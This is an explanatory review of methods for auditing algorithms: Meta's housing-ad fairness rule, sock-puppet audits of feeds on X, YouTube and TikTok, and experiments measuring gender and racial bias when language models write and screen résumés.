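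The baseline is each group's share of all the ad showings that the target audience received in the previous 30 days. If eᵍ is that share for group g, and dᵍ is the group's share of showings for the ad in question, then

variance = ½ × Σ |eᵍ − dᵍ|,

where the sum covers all the groups. Suppose men and women each account for half of the baseline, but men receive 40% of an ad's showings and women 60%. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, meaning that a tenth of the showings would have to move from women to men to match the baseline. Statisticians use the word "variance" for something else.

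Among housing ads shown at least 1,000 times, Meta has to keep this figure at or below 10% in 91.7% of ads for gender and 81% for estimated race. It estimates race with BISG and the same 50% threshold as in the North Carolina test, so errors in these estimates may well make some ads look more balanced than they are.

Complying with this rule might not remove the skew measured with paired ads. If the baseline is 50% women, one job ad could reach an audience that is 59% women and another an audience that is 41% women. Each ad has a variance of 9%, so both comply, but the skew between them is 18 percentage points.

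Imana and colleagues also point out that the rule counts showings instead of people, so an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. The rule also gives every ad the same weight, whatever its size. The researchers examined a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads, because Meta publishes data on them, and found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings. Meta could therefore meet its target for race while leaving most showings uncorrected, though the researchers do not claim that it does.

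An outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, checks compliance every four months. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. According to Imana and colleagues, Meta supplies totals for each ad, and Guidehouse recalculates the variance and compares the results with Meta's. Guidehouse's reports describe somewhat broader work. For the first, it tested Meta's calculations and use of BISG on artificial data that Guidehouse had created, and a report on a later period also covers how Meta samples the target audience. These checks can catch a programming error, but Guidehouse runs no ads itself, so it has little means of confirming that Meta's totals match what users saw. It also receives no information about costs.

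### The same ads with and without the correction

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running the same ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad and once without the label. As far as outsiders can tell, the label switches the system on. Advertisers must label real housing ads, so the researchers advertised other things: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each copy had a budget of $20. The researchers targeted each copy at a separate, randomly drawn list of 30,000 voters, because two identical ads would have competed for the same people. Random selection makes the lists comparable on average, although rival advertisers may by chance have bid more for the people on one list.

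The audit compared 36 pairs of ads, 18 for race and 18 for gender, with one labelled and one unlabelled ad in each pair. The variance for race was above 10% in all 18 unlabelled ads, but below 10% in all 18 labelled ads and below 5% in 15 of them. There was less room for improvement on gender because 15 of the 18 unlabelled ads were already below 5%.

The exact figures should be read with some caution because Meta does not publish its baseline for each ad. The researchers estimated it by averaging the audiences of their own labelled ads, which by construction brings those ads closer to the estimated baseline. The result is clear evidence that the label made audiences more alike from one ad to the next, but weaker evidence on whether they matched Meta's actual baseline.

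Under the correction, labelled ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same budget, and the cost of reaching each thousand people rose by 12%. Without the correction, the hair product ad went mainly to Black users and women. In four of six comparisons, the correction made the ad's audience more balanced, but the ad reached fewer people in both groups.

The voluntary extension to employment and credit ads, for which the settlement sets no targets, seemed much weaker. The hair product ad's audience was 60% to 65% Black when the ad had no label, 43% to 44% when it was labelled as a housing ad, and 55% to 60% when it was labelled as an employment or credit ad. This comparison used a single ad on three lists, so it does not measure employment ads in general, but it gives a reason to test them separately.

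Higher costs may be avoidable. The researchers split the $20 into four campaigns of $5, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. This usually reached more people in every group than the labelled ad did for the same money. Housing advertisers could not do this themselves, because Meta does not let them target by gender or race, but Meta could do it for them. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, written for the advocacy group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) suggests that platforms ask users which housing, job and credit ads they want to see, rather than predict it.

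Imana and colleagues ran these tests while Meta was still under court supervision. The U.S. Department of Justice announced in 2023 that the supervision would last until 27 June 2026, so the results cannot show how the system has worked since that date. Repeating the experiment would cost $40 in advertising per pair and would not require Meta's cooperation.

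## Audits of recommendation feeds

Researchers usually audit a recommendation feed, such as the stream of posts on X or videos on TikTok, by creating accounts and recording what the platform shows each one. The platform uses each account's reactions to choose what to show it next. After a few days, the feed reflects a combination of the account's displayed age or gender, its behaviour and the platform's earlier choices.

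### Feedback between user and feed

Suppose a platform sets tomorrow's share of gambling posts in an account's feed at a + bx, where x is today's share, a depends on the age the account displays, and b depends on how the account reacts to gambling posts. Let a be 4% for a younger age and 5% for an older one, and let b be 0 for an account that ignores gambling posts and 0.6 for one that reads them. The share then settles at a/(1 − b).

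| | Ignores gambling posts | Reads gambling posts |
|---|---|---|
| Displays a younger age | 4% | 10% |
| Displays an older age | 5% | 12.5% |

If an auditor scripted a "young" sock puppet to ignore gambling and an "old" one to read about it, the gap between them would be 8.5 percentage points, mostly because their scripts differ. To learn how the platform responds to age, the auditor has to compare accounts with the same script, which are in the same column. The gap there is 1 or 2.5 points, depending on the script.

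Morosini and colleagues call the comparison within a column the policy-conditional signal response. They treat the platform as an unknown function that takes an account's signals S and its history (everything it has seen and done so far) and returns the probability of each possible next post. The account responds according to a policy π, a rule that gives the probability of each action for any post. The post and the action then become part of the history. The response to a signal is the estimand given earlier, E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π], which keeps the policy the same. The scripted audit instead estimates E[Y | s₁, π₁] − E[Y | s₀, π₀], where the policy changes along with the signal.

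Two accounts that follow the same policy can still build up different histories. In the right-hand column, the older account starts with slightly more gambling posts, reads them by the same rule as the younger one, and so receives still more. This feedback widens the difference from 1 point to 2.5 points. The estimand rightly includes this growth, because a real user would experience it too. A platform can also respond to the same signal more strongly for one persona than for another, so there may be no single effect of age.

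### Changing age, gender and location on X

Morosini and colleagues ran their accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. They built 14 personas, eight left-leaning and six right-leaning, from census data and a typology by the polling organisation Pew Research Center that sorts Americans by political values. They planned 80 accounts per persona, with 20 in a baseline condition, 20 with a different age, 20 with a different gender and 20 with a different location. Only 826 of the 1,120 planned accounts got through registration, so about 15 ran for each persona and condition.

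Each account first followed others from X's page of suggested accounts. It then browsed eight times a day for about ten minutes. Four sessions were on the For You feed, where X's algorithm selects and ranks the posts, and four were on the Following feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Software labelled every post for toxicity, political leaning and polarization. A post counted as polarizing if it set social groups against each other in a moral conflict.

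The researchers measured how each signal affected "algorithmic lift", their term for the share of a kind of post in the For You feed minus its share in the Following feed. Averaged over all personas, the signals had little effect. An older age raised the lift for toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban location lowered the lift for polarizing posts by 1.6 points, but neither result was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Gender had no significant effect on any kind of post. These averages don't rule out modest effects. For political posts, the 95% interval for the effect of displaying a male name runs from −1.5 to +3.3 points.

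An average near zero can also hide effects in opposite directions. To check for this, the researchers jointly tested, for each kind of post, the hypothesis that none of the 42 combinations of persona and signal had an effect. The evidence against this hypothesis was strongest for left-leaning posts (F = 2.02, p < 0.001) and weakest for polarizing ones (F = 1.49, p = 0.022). For left-leaning posts, seven of the 42 effects were individually significant, compared with about two expected by chance.

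Morosini and colleagues conclude that X's response to a signal depends on the persona. The joint test alone cannot establish this, because it would also reject if a signal affected everyone equally, so the conclusion also relies on the near-zero averages. Some of the variation may come from the size or direction of the change, since one persona's age went from under 30 to over 65 and another's from 30–49 to under 30. For one persona, both the old and new locations were in California. The researchers assigned internet addresses only by state, so X had no change to detect, and any apparent effect of location on that persona is noise.

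The choice of outcome may also hide some effects. X might suggest different accounts to an older user than to a younger one. If those suggestions raised the share of right-leaning posts by five percentage points in both of the older user's feeds, the lift would stay the same and the experiment would show no effect of age.

### Comparing two feeds

The study's best-known figures come from the same accounts and compare X's two feeds. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) introduced this kind of comparison when X was still called Twitter. The company had kept a randomly chosen control group, including nearly two million daily active accounts, on a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream political right more than the mainstream left.

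Morosini and colleagues had no such access, so they had each account browse both feeds. If r̄ is the average share of a kind of post in a feed, then

amplification = (r̄ in For You ÷ r̄ in Following − 1) × 100%.

The For You shares in the table are calculated from the other figures.

| Kind of post | Following | For You | Amplification | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14.2% | +9.1% to +19.8% |
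| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3% | +15.8% to +31.9% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1% | −14.6% to +2.1% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2% | +14.4% to +69.7% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3% | +23.7% to +41.6% |
| By widely followed authors | 64.5% | 66.7% | +3.4% | −6.1% to +16.7% |

Toxic posts had the largest percentage increase, but they were rare, so the feed showed about 1.5 more of them per hundred posts. It showed over five more political posts per hundred, despite a much smaller percentage increase, because political posts were more common to begin with.

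The results also differed by the persona's politics. The For You feed had 80% more toxic posts than the Following feed for left-leaning personas, and no significant difference for right-leaning ones. The For You feed amplified right-leaning posts by similar amounts for both groups (22% and 25%) and reduced left-leaning posts by 17% for right-leaning personas. It did not amplify left-leaning posts for left-leaning personas, so the algorithm was not simply giving people more of what they agreed with.

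*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* suggests a possible reason. Democrats on X may reply to posts that clash with their values, and the algorithm may count those replies as interest and show them more such posts. The study leaves a causal test to future work. The accounts run by Morosini and colleagues could not reply, but they often opened the replies to a post, which X may also count as interest.

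These figures combine the effects of several differences between the two feeds, whereas the researchers assigned age, gender and location at random and changed only one at a time. The Following feed contains only posts from followed accounts, while the For You feed also draws on the rest of X. Suppose 4% of posts from followed accounts are toxic, compared with 6% elsewhere. A feed that took half its posts at random from each source would be 5% toxic, an amplification of 25%, although nothing in the ranking favoured toxic posts. Morosini and colleagues therefore describe their figures as the full change from switching feeds and do not attribute them to ranking alone.

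They also checked whether browsing one feed had altered the other. The amplification of polarizing posts was 48% on the first day and 33% over the first week, and then barely changed. They take this stability as evidence against a substantial spillover between feeds, but a spillover that took full effect within a week would produce the same pattern.

### Separating choice from recommendation on YouTube

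In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) studied whether people watch extreme political videos because YouTube recommends them or because they choose them. Unlike Morosini and colleagues, who varied the signal and kept behaviour constant, they varied behaviour among bots with the same viewing history.

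The researchers took the viewing histories of 125 people from a panel of US desktop users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos the person had watched. Of the other three, one always played the top recommended video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar recommendations, and one picked at random from the homepage recommendations.

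Each video had a score for how partisan its channel was. The researchers defined the user's preference as a difference,

preference = score of the real user's path − score of the rule-following path.

A positive difference means the person watched more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have supplied. For viewers of centrist news, the difference was small. For far-right viewers, it was positive and grew with the number of far-right videos among the first 60. Each such video added about 0.003 to the difference between the person's path and the top-of-sidebar path, so thirty would add about 0.09, slightly more than one standard deviation of the partisan scores. The researchers conclude that YouTube's recommendations, if anything, moderated what people watched.

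In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a centrist person's videos. Far-right videos largely disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos. On the homepage, a few remained after 90, and the partisan lean faded more slowly for bots with a longer far-right history.

The evidence is fairly strong that the sidebar does not lead passive viewers towards extremism, but weaker on whether recommendations help people who are already looking for extreme videos. Suppose 3 of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far-right and a viewer always clicks on one of them. The bot that picks at random watches far-right videos a tenth of the time, and the formula attributes the remaining 90 percentage points to the viewer's preference. But the viewer might never have found those videos without the sidebar.

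The real histories also come from people who used YouTube with recommendations on, and those recommendations may have helped form their tastes. To see what people would watch without recommendations, researchers would have to remove the recommendations for some real users. Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge that their study was not a true field experiment, since the bots replayed the histories months later and at about twice the original speed.

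### Advertising to minors on TikTok

In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova and colleagues used paired accounts to test whether TikTok complies with Article 28(2) of the DSA, which forbids platforms to show minors advertisements based on profiling. In December 2025, each account browsed TikTok from a German internet address for an hour a day over ten days. The researchers registered the "minor" accounts as aged 16 or 17 and the "adult" accounts as 20 or 21, close enough that generational differences in taste should matter little. One pair simulated an interest in beauty videos, one in fitness and one in gaming. The researchers dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because they could not label its videos reliably.

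They separated formal ads, which a company pays TikTok to show, from promotional posts by influencers and brands, which bring TikTok no such payment. For each account, they calculated

profiling effect = share of ads on the account's own topic − share on that topic among ads shown to other accounts of the same age.

The minor who liked gaming saw 44 promotional posts, of which 41 (93%) were about gaming. The other two minors saw 193, none of them about gaming, so the profiling effect was 93 percentage points. The effect was 86 points for the minor who liked beauty and 84 points for the minor who liked fitness.

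The researchers describe these effects as five to eight times larger than those for formal ads shown to adults, but the two groups in that comparison differ in both age and kind of ad. For the same kind of promotional post, the effects for adults were 60 points for beauty, 67 for fitness and 87 for gaming. The minors' effects were larger by 26, 16 and 6 points, and each difference comes from only two accounts.

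The profiling effect also compares accounts that behaved differently, since the gaming account had liked gaming videos and the others had not. It shows that TikTok responded to those likes. But if nearly all the videos in a feed are about gaming, most of the promotional ones will be too, even if TikTok ignores whether a video is promotional. Comparing the topics of promotional and ordinary videos within each feed would show whether TikTok targets promotional videos more closely than other videos.

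The three minors saw only 28 formal ads between them, while the adults saw more than 500. The researchers conclude that TikTok complied with Article 28(2). TikTok clearly shows minors fewer formal ads, but 28 are too few to show that it did not profile the minors who saw them. Three of the gaming minor's seven formal ads were about gaming, compared with two of the 21 shown to the other minors. The difference is significant by the researchers' test, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.08.

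### Error without a correct feed

Matias and colleagues could count mistakes in their audit of ad rules because Facebook had published a policy that each ad either met or broke. Recommendation feeds have no comparable policy specifying which posts a particular person ought to see. *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* (2024) argues similarly that the idea of amplification presupposes a baseline that is hard to specify. An auditor still has to choose a standard, and the same feed can pass under one standard and fail under another.

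Audits of recommendation feeds usually use a chronological feed as the baseline. Its rule is simple and anyone can check it, Twitter used it before 2016, and the auditor does not have to decide which posts are good. Where a platform offers both feeds, users can also learn from the comparison what would change if they switched.

A chronological feed favours whoever posts most. If a user follows a newspaper that posts 50 times a day and a friend who posts once a week, the feed will contain 350 of the newspaper's posts for every one of the friend's. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models the chronological feed this way, with each followed account's visibility proportional to how much it posts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) notes that this left Twitter's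 chronological timeline open to spam that its engagement-based timeline resisted.

The chronological feed may also reflect the algorithm's past effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid nearly 5,000 real users to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on a randomly assigned feed. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those assigned to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological one. Switching users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not significantly change whom they followed, so their chronological feeds still reflected accounts they had found through the algorithm. An auditor who used such a feed as the baseline would underestimate the algorithm's total effect.

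The new accounts run by Morosini and colleagues had a similar problem, because they chose whom to follow from X's suggestions. Their Following feeds contained more than twice as many right-leaning posts as left-leaning ones, although most of the personas leaned left. The suggestions or the volume of posts from each side after the election could explain this. In either case, the +23% is a change from a baseline that already leaned right.

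A chronological baseline makes less sense on TikTok, where most viewing happens in a feed that does not depend on whom a user follows. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) instead used symmetry between the parties as its standard. In 323 week-long runs, the researchers trained some accounts on Democratic videos and others on Republican ones. Republican accounts then received about 11.5% more content that matched their side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side, much of it attacks on Democrats. The skew was larger than the researchers' models predicted from public figures such as likes and views. They could not tell whether TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else caused it. If one party's supporters make more videos, a feed would have to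 favour the other party's videos to be symmetrical.

A platform cannot as easily dispute its own stated policy. TikTok requires creators to label promotional posts and says it uses signs such as discount codes to flag commercial content. In the audit by Solarova and colleagues, only 14 of the 237 promotional posts shown to minors carried a label, so most of them violated TikTok's policy. However, many policies commit platforms only to showing "relevant" content, which is too vague for any experiment to disprove. A company can also avoid failing by promising less, and a policy that sets requirements for creators doesn't specify how many violations the company itself should catch.

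A legal duty comes from outside the company and can carry penalties, but it covers only what legislators defined. The DSA counts something as an advertisement only if the platform receives payment to promote it. It requires TikTok to let creators label other promotional posts, and TikTok does so. The same 237 posts therefore fall outside Article 28(2)'s ban on profiling, however closely they match a child's interests. Solarova and colleagues argue that the law should define advertising by its commercial purpose, which would bring these posts under the ban.

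Some legal duties don't depend on which posts belong in a feed. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram users had trouble finding a feed without profiling and keeping it selected, as DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) explains. A court ruled against Meta in October 2025, and Meta changed its apps for Dutch users in January 2026. Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026) reports that Meta lost its appeal in March. By then the company no longer contested that it had violated the DSA, according to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom*. An auditor can test compliance by selecting the feed without profiling, closing the app and reopening it. But this test doesn't measure what the profiled feed shows, and the duty doesn't limit what that feed contains.

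Auditors can also take their standard of error from the people who use the feed. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) began with parents in Kyrgyzstan who feared that YouTube was teaching their children to speak Russian instead of Kyrgyz. Accounts that watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons tended to receive fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than new accounts with no history. This looks like an error whichever language children should speak, because the feed moved away from what the account had watched. But the standard does not transfer easily to other countries. When the researchers repeated the audit in Algeria, YouTube most often recommended recitations from the Quran, not videos in French, the former colonial language. They could not interpret this result without knowing what concerned people there.

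## Audits of automated hiring and language models

Hiring software is easier to judge than a recommendation feed, because two applicants with the same qualifications should get the same score. Researchers can therefore reuse Bertrand and Mullainathan's design. They keep the qualifications on a résumé fixed, randomly assign a name or a stated gender, and record the software's score or whether it shortlists the applicant. Most of these experiments test a general-purpose language model told to act as a recruiter.

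### Testing a model on its own

Researchers can submit every version of every résumé to a language model as often as they like, because the model has no record of earlier requests unless someone supplies it. An employer would notice if the same résumé kept arriving under new names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models separately, comparing a Black and a white applicant at 24,024 job postings for each model.

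Let n be the number of pairs, b the number in which the model would call back only the white applicant, and c the number in which it would call back only the Black one. The callback gap is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n. If the model's two answers differed in 4% of the 24,024 pairs, the margin of error would be about 0.25 percentage points. Bertrand and Mullainathan's 4,870 résumés gave a margin of about 1.5 points.

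That precision applies only to the one model tested, with the names and instructions the researchers chose. Testing another 24,000 pairs would not show whether the result holds when an employer rewords the instructions or a vendor updates the model. Large samples also make trivial gaps statistically significant, so the size of a gap matters more here than its p-value.

A test of a model alone is a laboratory experiment. The researchers write the instructions, pick the rating scale and supply the résumés, whereas in practice an employer would decide these things. An employer's system may also delete names before scoring, reject anyone without a work permit, and pass the ranked list to a recruiter who reads only the first page. Such a system could limit the harm from a biased model, but the recruiter could still discriminate even if the model were unbiased. An audit study in the strict sense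 would send applications to real vacancies and wait for replies, as Kline and his co-authors did, but it could not separate the software's effect from the recruiter's.

Researchers do not always make this distinction. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) call their tests of models "correspondence experiments". They note in a supplement that researchers in human-computer interaction sometimes call such tests "algorithm audits".

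### The main experiments

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models on more than 500 résumés in nine occupations. Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. Search tools use them to find the documents closest to a query. In this study, the query was a job description and the documents were résumés, to which the researchers had added names associated with Black or white men or women.

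Gaebler and colleagues took real applications for teaching jobs in a large American public school district, altered names and other cues, and asked language models to rate each candidate's suitability. Their results largely held when they changed which application materials the models received or how they framed the task.

An and colleagues (2025) invented about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned work experience, education and skills. They describe the experiment in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024.

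In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) examined whether audits of language models leave out too much of the context of real hiring. In a simple set-up, telling a model not to discriminate had seemed to remove the gaps between groups. The researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, gaps appeared even though the model was told not to discriminate.

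In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 27 models on 177 occupations, far more jobs than the other studies covered. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave models pairs of résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better.

| Study | Outcome | Gender | Race |
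|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Rank by similarity to the job description | Female names favoured in 11% of comparisons | White names favoured in 85% of comparisons |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Suitability rating | Women slightly favoured | Non-white candidates slightly favoured |
| An and colleagues | Score, converted to a chance of being hired | Women favoured | Black men disadvantaged; the race and gender gaps are about 1 to 3 points |
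| Karvonen and Marks | Decision to interview | Women favoured | Black candidates favoured; interview rates differ by up to 12% |
| Wang and colleagues | Hiring decision | Women favoured | Black candidates favoured |
| Rozado | Choice between two résumés | Women favoured | Not tested |

The effect sizes are not comparable. Wilson and Caliskan's percentages count the comparisons in which a group had a statistically significant advantage, so they measure how consistently the models favoured white names, not how strongly. Karvonen and Marks's 12% is the largest difference in any scenario they tested. An and colleagues' figures describe applicants near a particular cutoff.

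Wang and colleagues also found that the models disadvantaged disabled candidates, so a general tendency to favour minorities cannot explain all of their results.

### Why the directions disagree

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the type of model. Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models measure only similarity between texts, so they may reproduce associations between names and jobs in their training text. The chat models in the other studies also went through alignment, later training that shapes how a model responds to people. Wang and colleagues state in their title that alignment amplifies the role of race, gender and disability. That could explain why chat models often favour groups that human employers have disfavoured. But comparing the older study with the newer ones cannot confirm this, because the résumés, tasks and outcomes also differed.

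Adding a name to a résumé can raise or lower the score a chat model gives it. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included a version of each résumé without a name as a control. One version of Google's Gemini scored an underqualified candidate for a fraud-related job lower when the résumé had a Black, Hispanic or white name than when it had no name. A version of Claude scored a well-qualified candidate for a human resources job higher with either a male or a female name than with no name. Comparing only the named résumés might have shown no gap between groups in either case. The control shows that adding a name changed the score, but this would not be racial or gender discrimination if every name had the same effect.

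The wording of the job advertisement matters too. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six models play recruiters and job seekers, and compared inclusive advertisements with ones whose language subtly excluded some groups. The exclusionary language lowered scores by 0.73 points on a ten-point scale even when no race was stated. When the models played job seekers of a stated race and gender, Black personas had the lowest scores under that language, 6.80 for women and 6.78 for men. Gender differences within each race were at most 0.16 points. Each condition had only 120 responses, or about 20 per model, so the study provides little evidence about any one model.

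The size of a measured gap can depend on which outcome an audit uses. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* reports that models chose women more often when they had to pick from a pair but came close to parity when they assessed each résumé separately. This may be because separate scores often tie. Suppose a model gives a man and a woman the same score in 90% of pairs, and each scores higher in 5% by the same margin, so the average scores are equal. If the model has to choose and picks the woman in 60% of the ties, it will choose women in 59% of all pairs (0.9 × 60% + 5%).

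Both measures are valid, but they suit different uses of the model. Separate scores are relevant to an employer who interviews everyone with a score of at least 8 out of 10, and forced choices to one who asks the model for the best candidate. Paired choices also depend on which résumé comes first, as Rozado's title suggests, so researchers need to randomize the order or run every pair both ways.

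### A study with an average gap near zero

In November 2026, the journal PNAS published *Automating inequality?*, an experiment by researchers at Bocconi University in Milan. Many applicants now use a language model to write their résumés, and the study tested both the writing and the screening of résumés. Elass (2024) had registered a plan with three conditions in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. The researchers would tell the model that the job seeker was a woman, that the job seeker was a man, or nothing about the job seeker's gender.

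A published experiment used six models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to generate 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, reports that the women's résumés put more emphasis on friendliness and helping colleagues. After the researchers deleted names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a separate program could still identify the intended gender 81% of the time.

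The models then scored the résumés. They scored female candidates about 2.7% lower than male ones in occupations where women hold no more than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same proportion where women hold more than 80%. The average gap across all occupations was near zero, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026).

Two things could lower a woman's score, her stated gender and the way the model had written her résumé. Let S(D, g) be the score of document D with stated gender g, and let D_w and D_m be résumés that a model wrote for a woman and a man with the same background. Then

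S(D_w, w) − S(D_m, m) = [S(D_w, w) − S(D_w, m)] + [S(D_w, m) − S(D_m, m)].

The first bracket is the effect of the label on a fixed document, and the second is the effect of the writing. Suppose the woman's résumé scores 76 as written and 77 with the label changed to male, while the man's scores 78. The label and the writing each account for one point of the gap. The Bocconi team found that both mattered. An experiment that only swaps names on a finished résumé would measure the effect of the label but not the effect of the writing.

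The effect of a score difference as small as 2.7% depends on the cutoff. In an invented example, men's scores average 80 and women's 77.8, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8.

| Score needed for the shortlist | Men who qualify | Women who qualify | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 89% | 84% | 0.93 |
| 90 | 10.6% | 6.4% | 0.60 |

The Bocconi team also simulated this step. In occupations that were less than 10% women, a female candidate was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening.

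Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, suggests in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that the opposing gaps explain why earlier studies contradicted one another. His explanation fits Gaebler and colleagues' result, since women hold most teaching jobs in American schools, but it fits Wang and colleagues' result less well, because they found an advantage for women across 177 occupations. The choice of occupations is probably one of several causes of the contradictions.

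Carrasco Farré also argues that auditors should examine hiring systems one occupation at a time, which takes far more data than estimating an overall average. The 35,280 résumés include only 60 for each combination of occupation and model. These are enough to compare broad groups of occupations but too few to judge how one model treats, say, female electricians.

The results also depended on how the researchers indicated gender. When they stated the candidate's gender, the models recommended 1.6% less pay for women on average, about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with an especially wide pay gap, the difference reached about $186. When a name signalled gender instead, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, but GPT 5.4 recommended more. A vendor that tested GPT 5.4 only with names might conclude that it did not recommend lower pay for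 women.

Asking the models to be neutral barely reduced the gaps. Telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20% regardless of occupation, which distorted scores far more than the bias it was meant to correct. Adding details of education and experience made the writing less stereotyped but did not remove the bias in scoring. Changing the model itself worked better. Karvonen and Marks located the directions in its internal activity that represent race and gender and neutralised them, which brought most gaps below 1%.

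The experiment covered English-language résumés and the US labour market, and no employer acted on the scores. It measured how the six models behaved under these conditions, but not how many women have lost interviews because of the models.

### A repeatable test for applicant tracking systems

Employers use applicant tracking systems to collect, sort and rank applications. Vendors retrain the ranking software often, so the results of a test that takes months to prepare may apply to a version that no longer exists. Yashwant and colleagues propose an automated test that uses the language-model résumés described earlier and that a company could run after each update.

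The base résumés include both qualified and unqualified candidates. If all the candidates were qualified, a system could pass the test by inflating the score of everyone from a protected group, including people who cannot do the job. The test checks that qualified candidates stay on the shortlist when their demographic details change, and that unqualified candidates stay off it.

For each altered version, the program calculates nine measures, including the change in score, the change in rank, and the share of qualified candidates on the shortlist. Fixed thresholds sort each result into "pass", "investigate" or "fail". The researchers want companies to set the thresholds before seeing any results, since a company could otherwise adjust them until every result passed.

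They tried the method on a stand-in ranking model, with five jobs, 100 invented candidates per job and ten versions of each résumé. Of the 90 results, none was rated "fail" and four were rated "investigate". Three of those four concerned ranking quality, and one of the three came from the neutral résumés, so it cannot be evidence of demographic bias.

Some of the measures understate how much demographic details affected the shortlists. One is the flip rate, the share of all candidates who move on or off the shortlist when their demographic details change. It never exceeded 3.2%, below the 5% limit, but each shortlist had only ten places for 100 candidates. Across the five jobs, a rate of 3.2% means that eight of the 500 candidates lost a place and eight gained one. The eight who lost a place were 16% of the 50 people originally shortlisted.

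A more serious weakness is that the program ranks each group of 100 résumés separately, so the neutral résumés are never compared with those of, for example, older women. If the software took the same number of points off every older woman, their order would not change. The same ten people would make the shortlist, and every measure based on ranks would show a perfect result. Only the change in score would reveal the penalty. A better test would put each altered résumé back among the neutral ones and check whether it still reaches the top ten, because real applicants compete with people from other groups.

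The altered résumés also combine several characteristics. The version with the largest changes in score and rank described an older woman with a disability, and the test cannot show which of the three characteristics mattered, or whether only the combination did. Varying one characteristic at a time would show which ones matter on their own. A full factorial design, which tests every combination, would also show whether only the combination matters.

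### Four million real applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* uses decisions that a working system had already made. The researchers' own account, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, describes 4 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,700 job postings at about 150 employers. One vendor's software had marked each application "recommend" or "do not recommend".

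The researchers applied the four-fifths rule, a guideline US regulators adopted in 1978, which flags a selection process when one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. By this measure, 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to a position where the software's recommendations had an adverse impact on their group. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants as often as the most favoured group, about 40,000 more applications, or 1% of the total, would have advanced.

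When the researchers pooled all the positions, the adverse impact disappeared. An invented example shows how this can happen.

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 600 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.67 |
| Finance | 200 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.50 |
| Both | 800 of 2,000 | 800 of 2,000 | 1.00 |

The vendor could truthfully report equal rates overall, even though a Black applicant for the finance job had half the chance of a white applicant. Gender differences also cancelled out overall in the Bocconi experiment.

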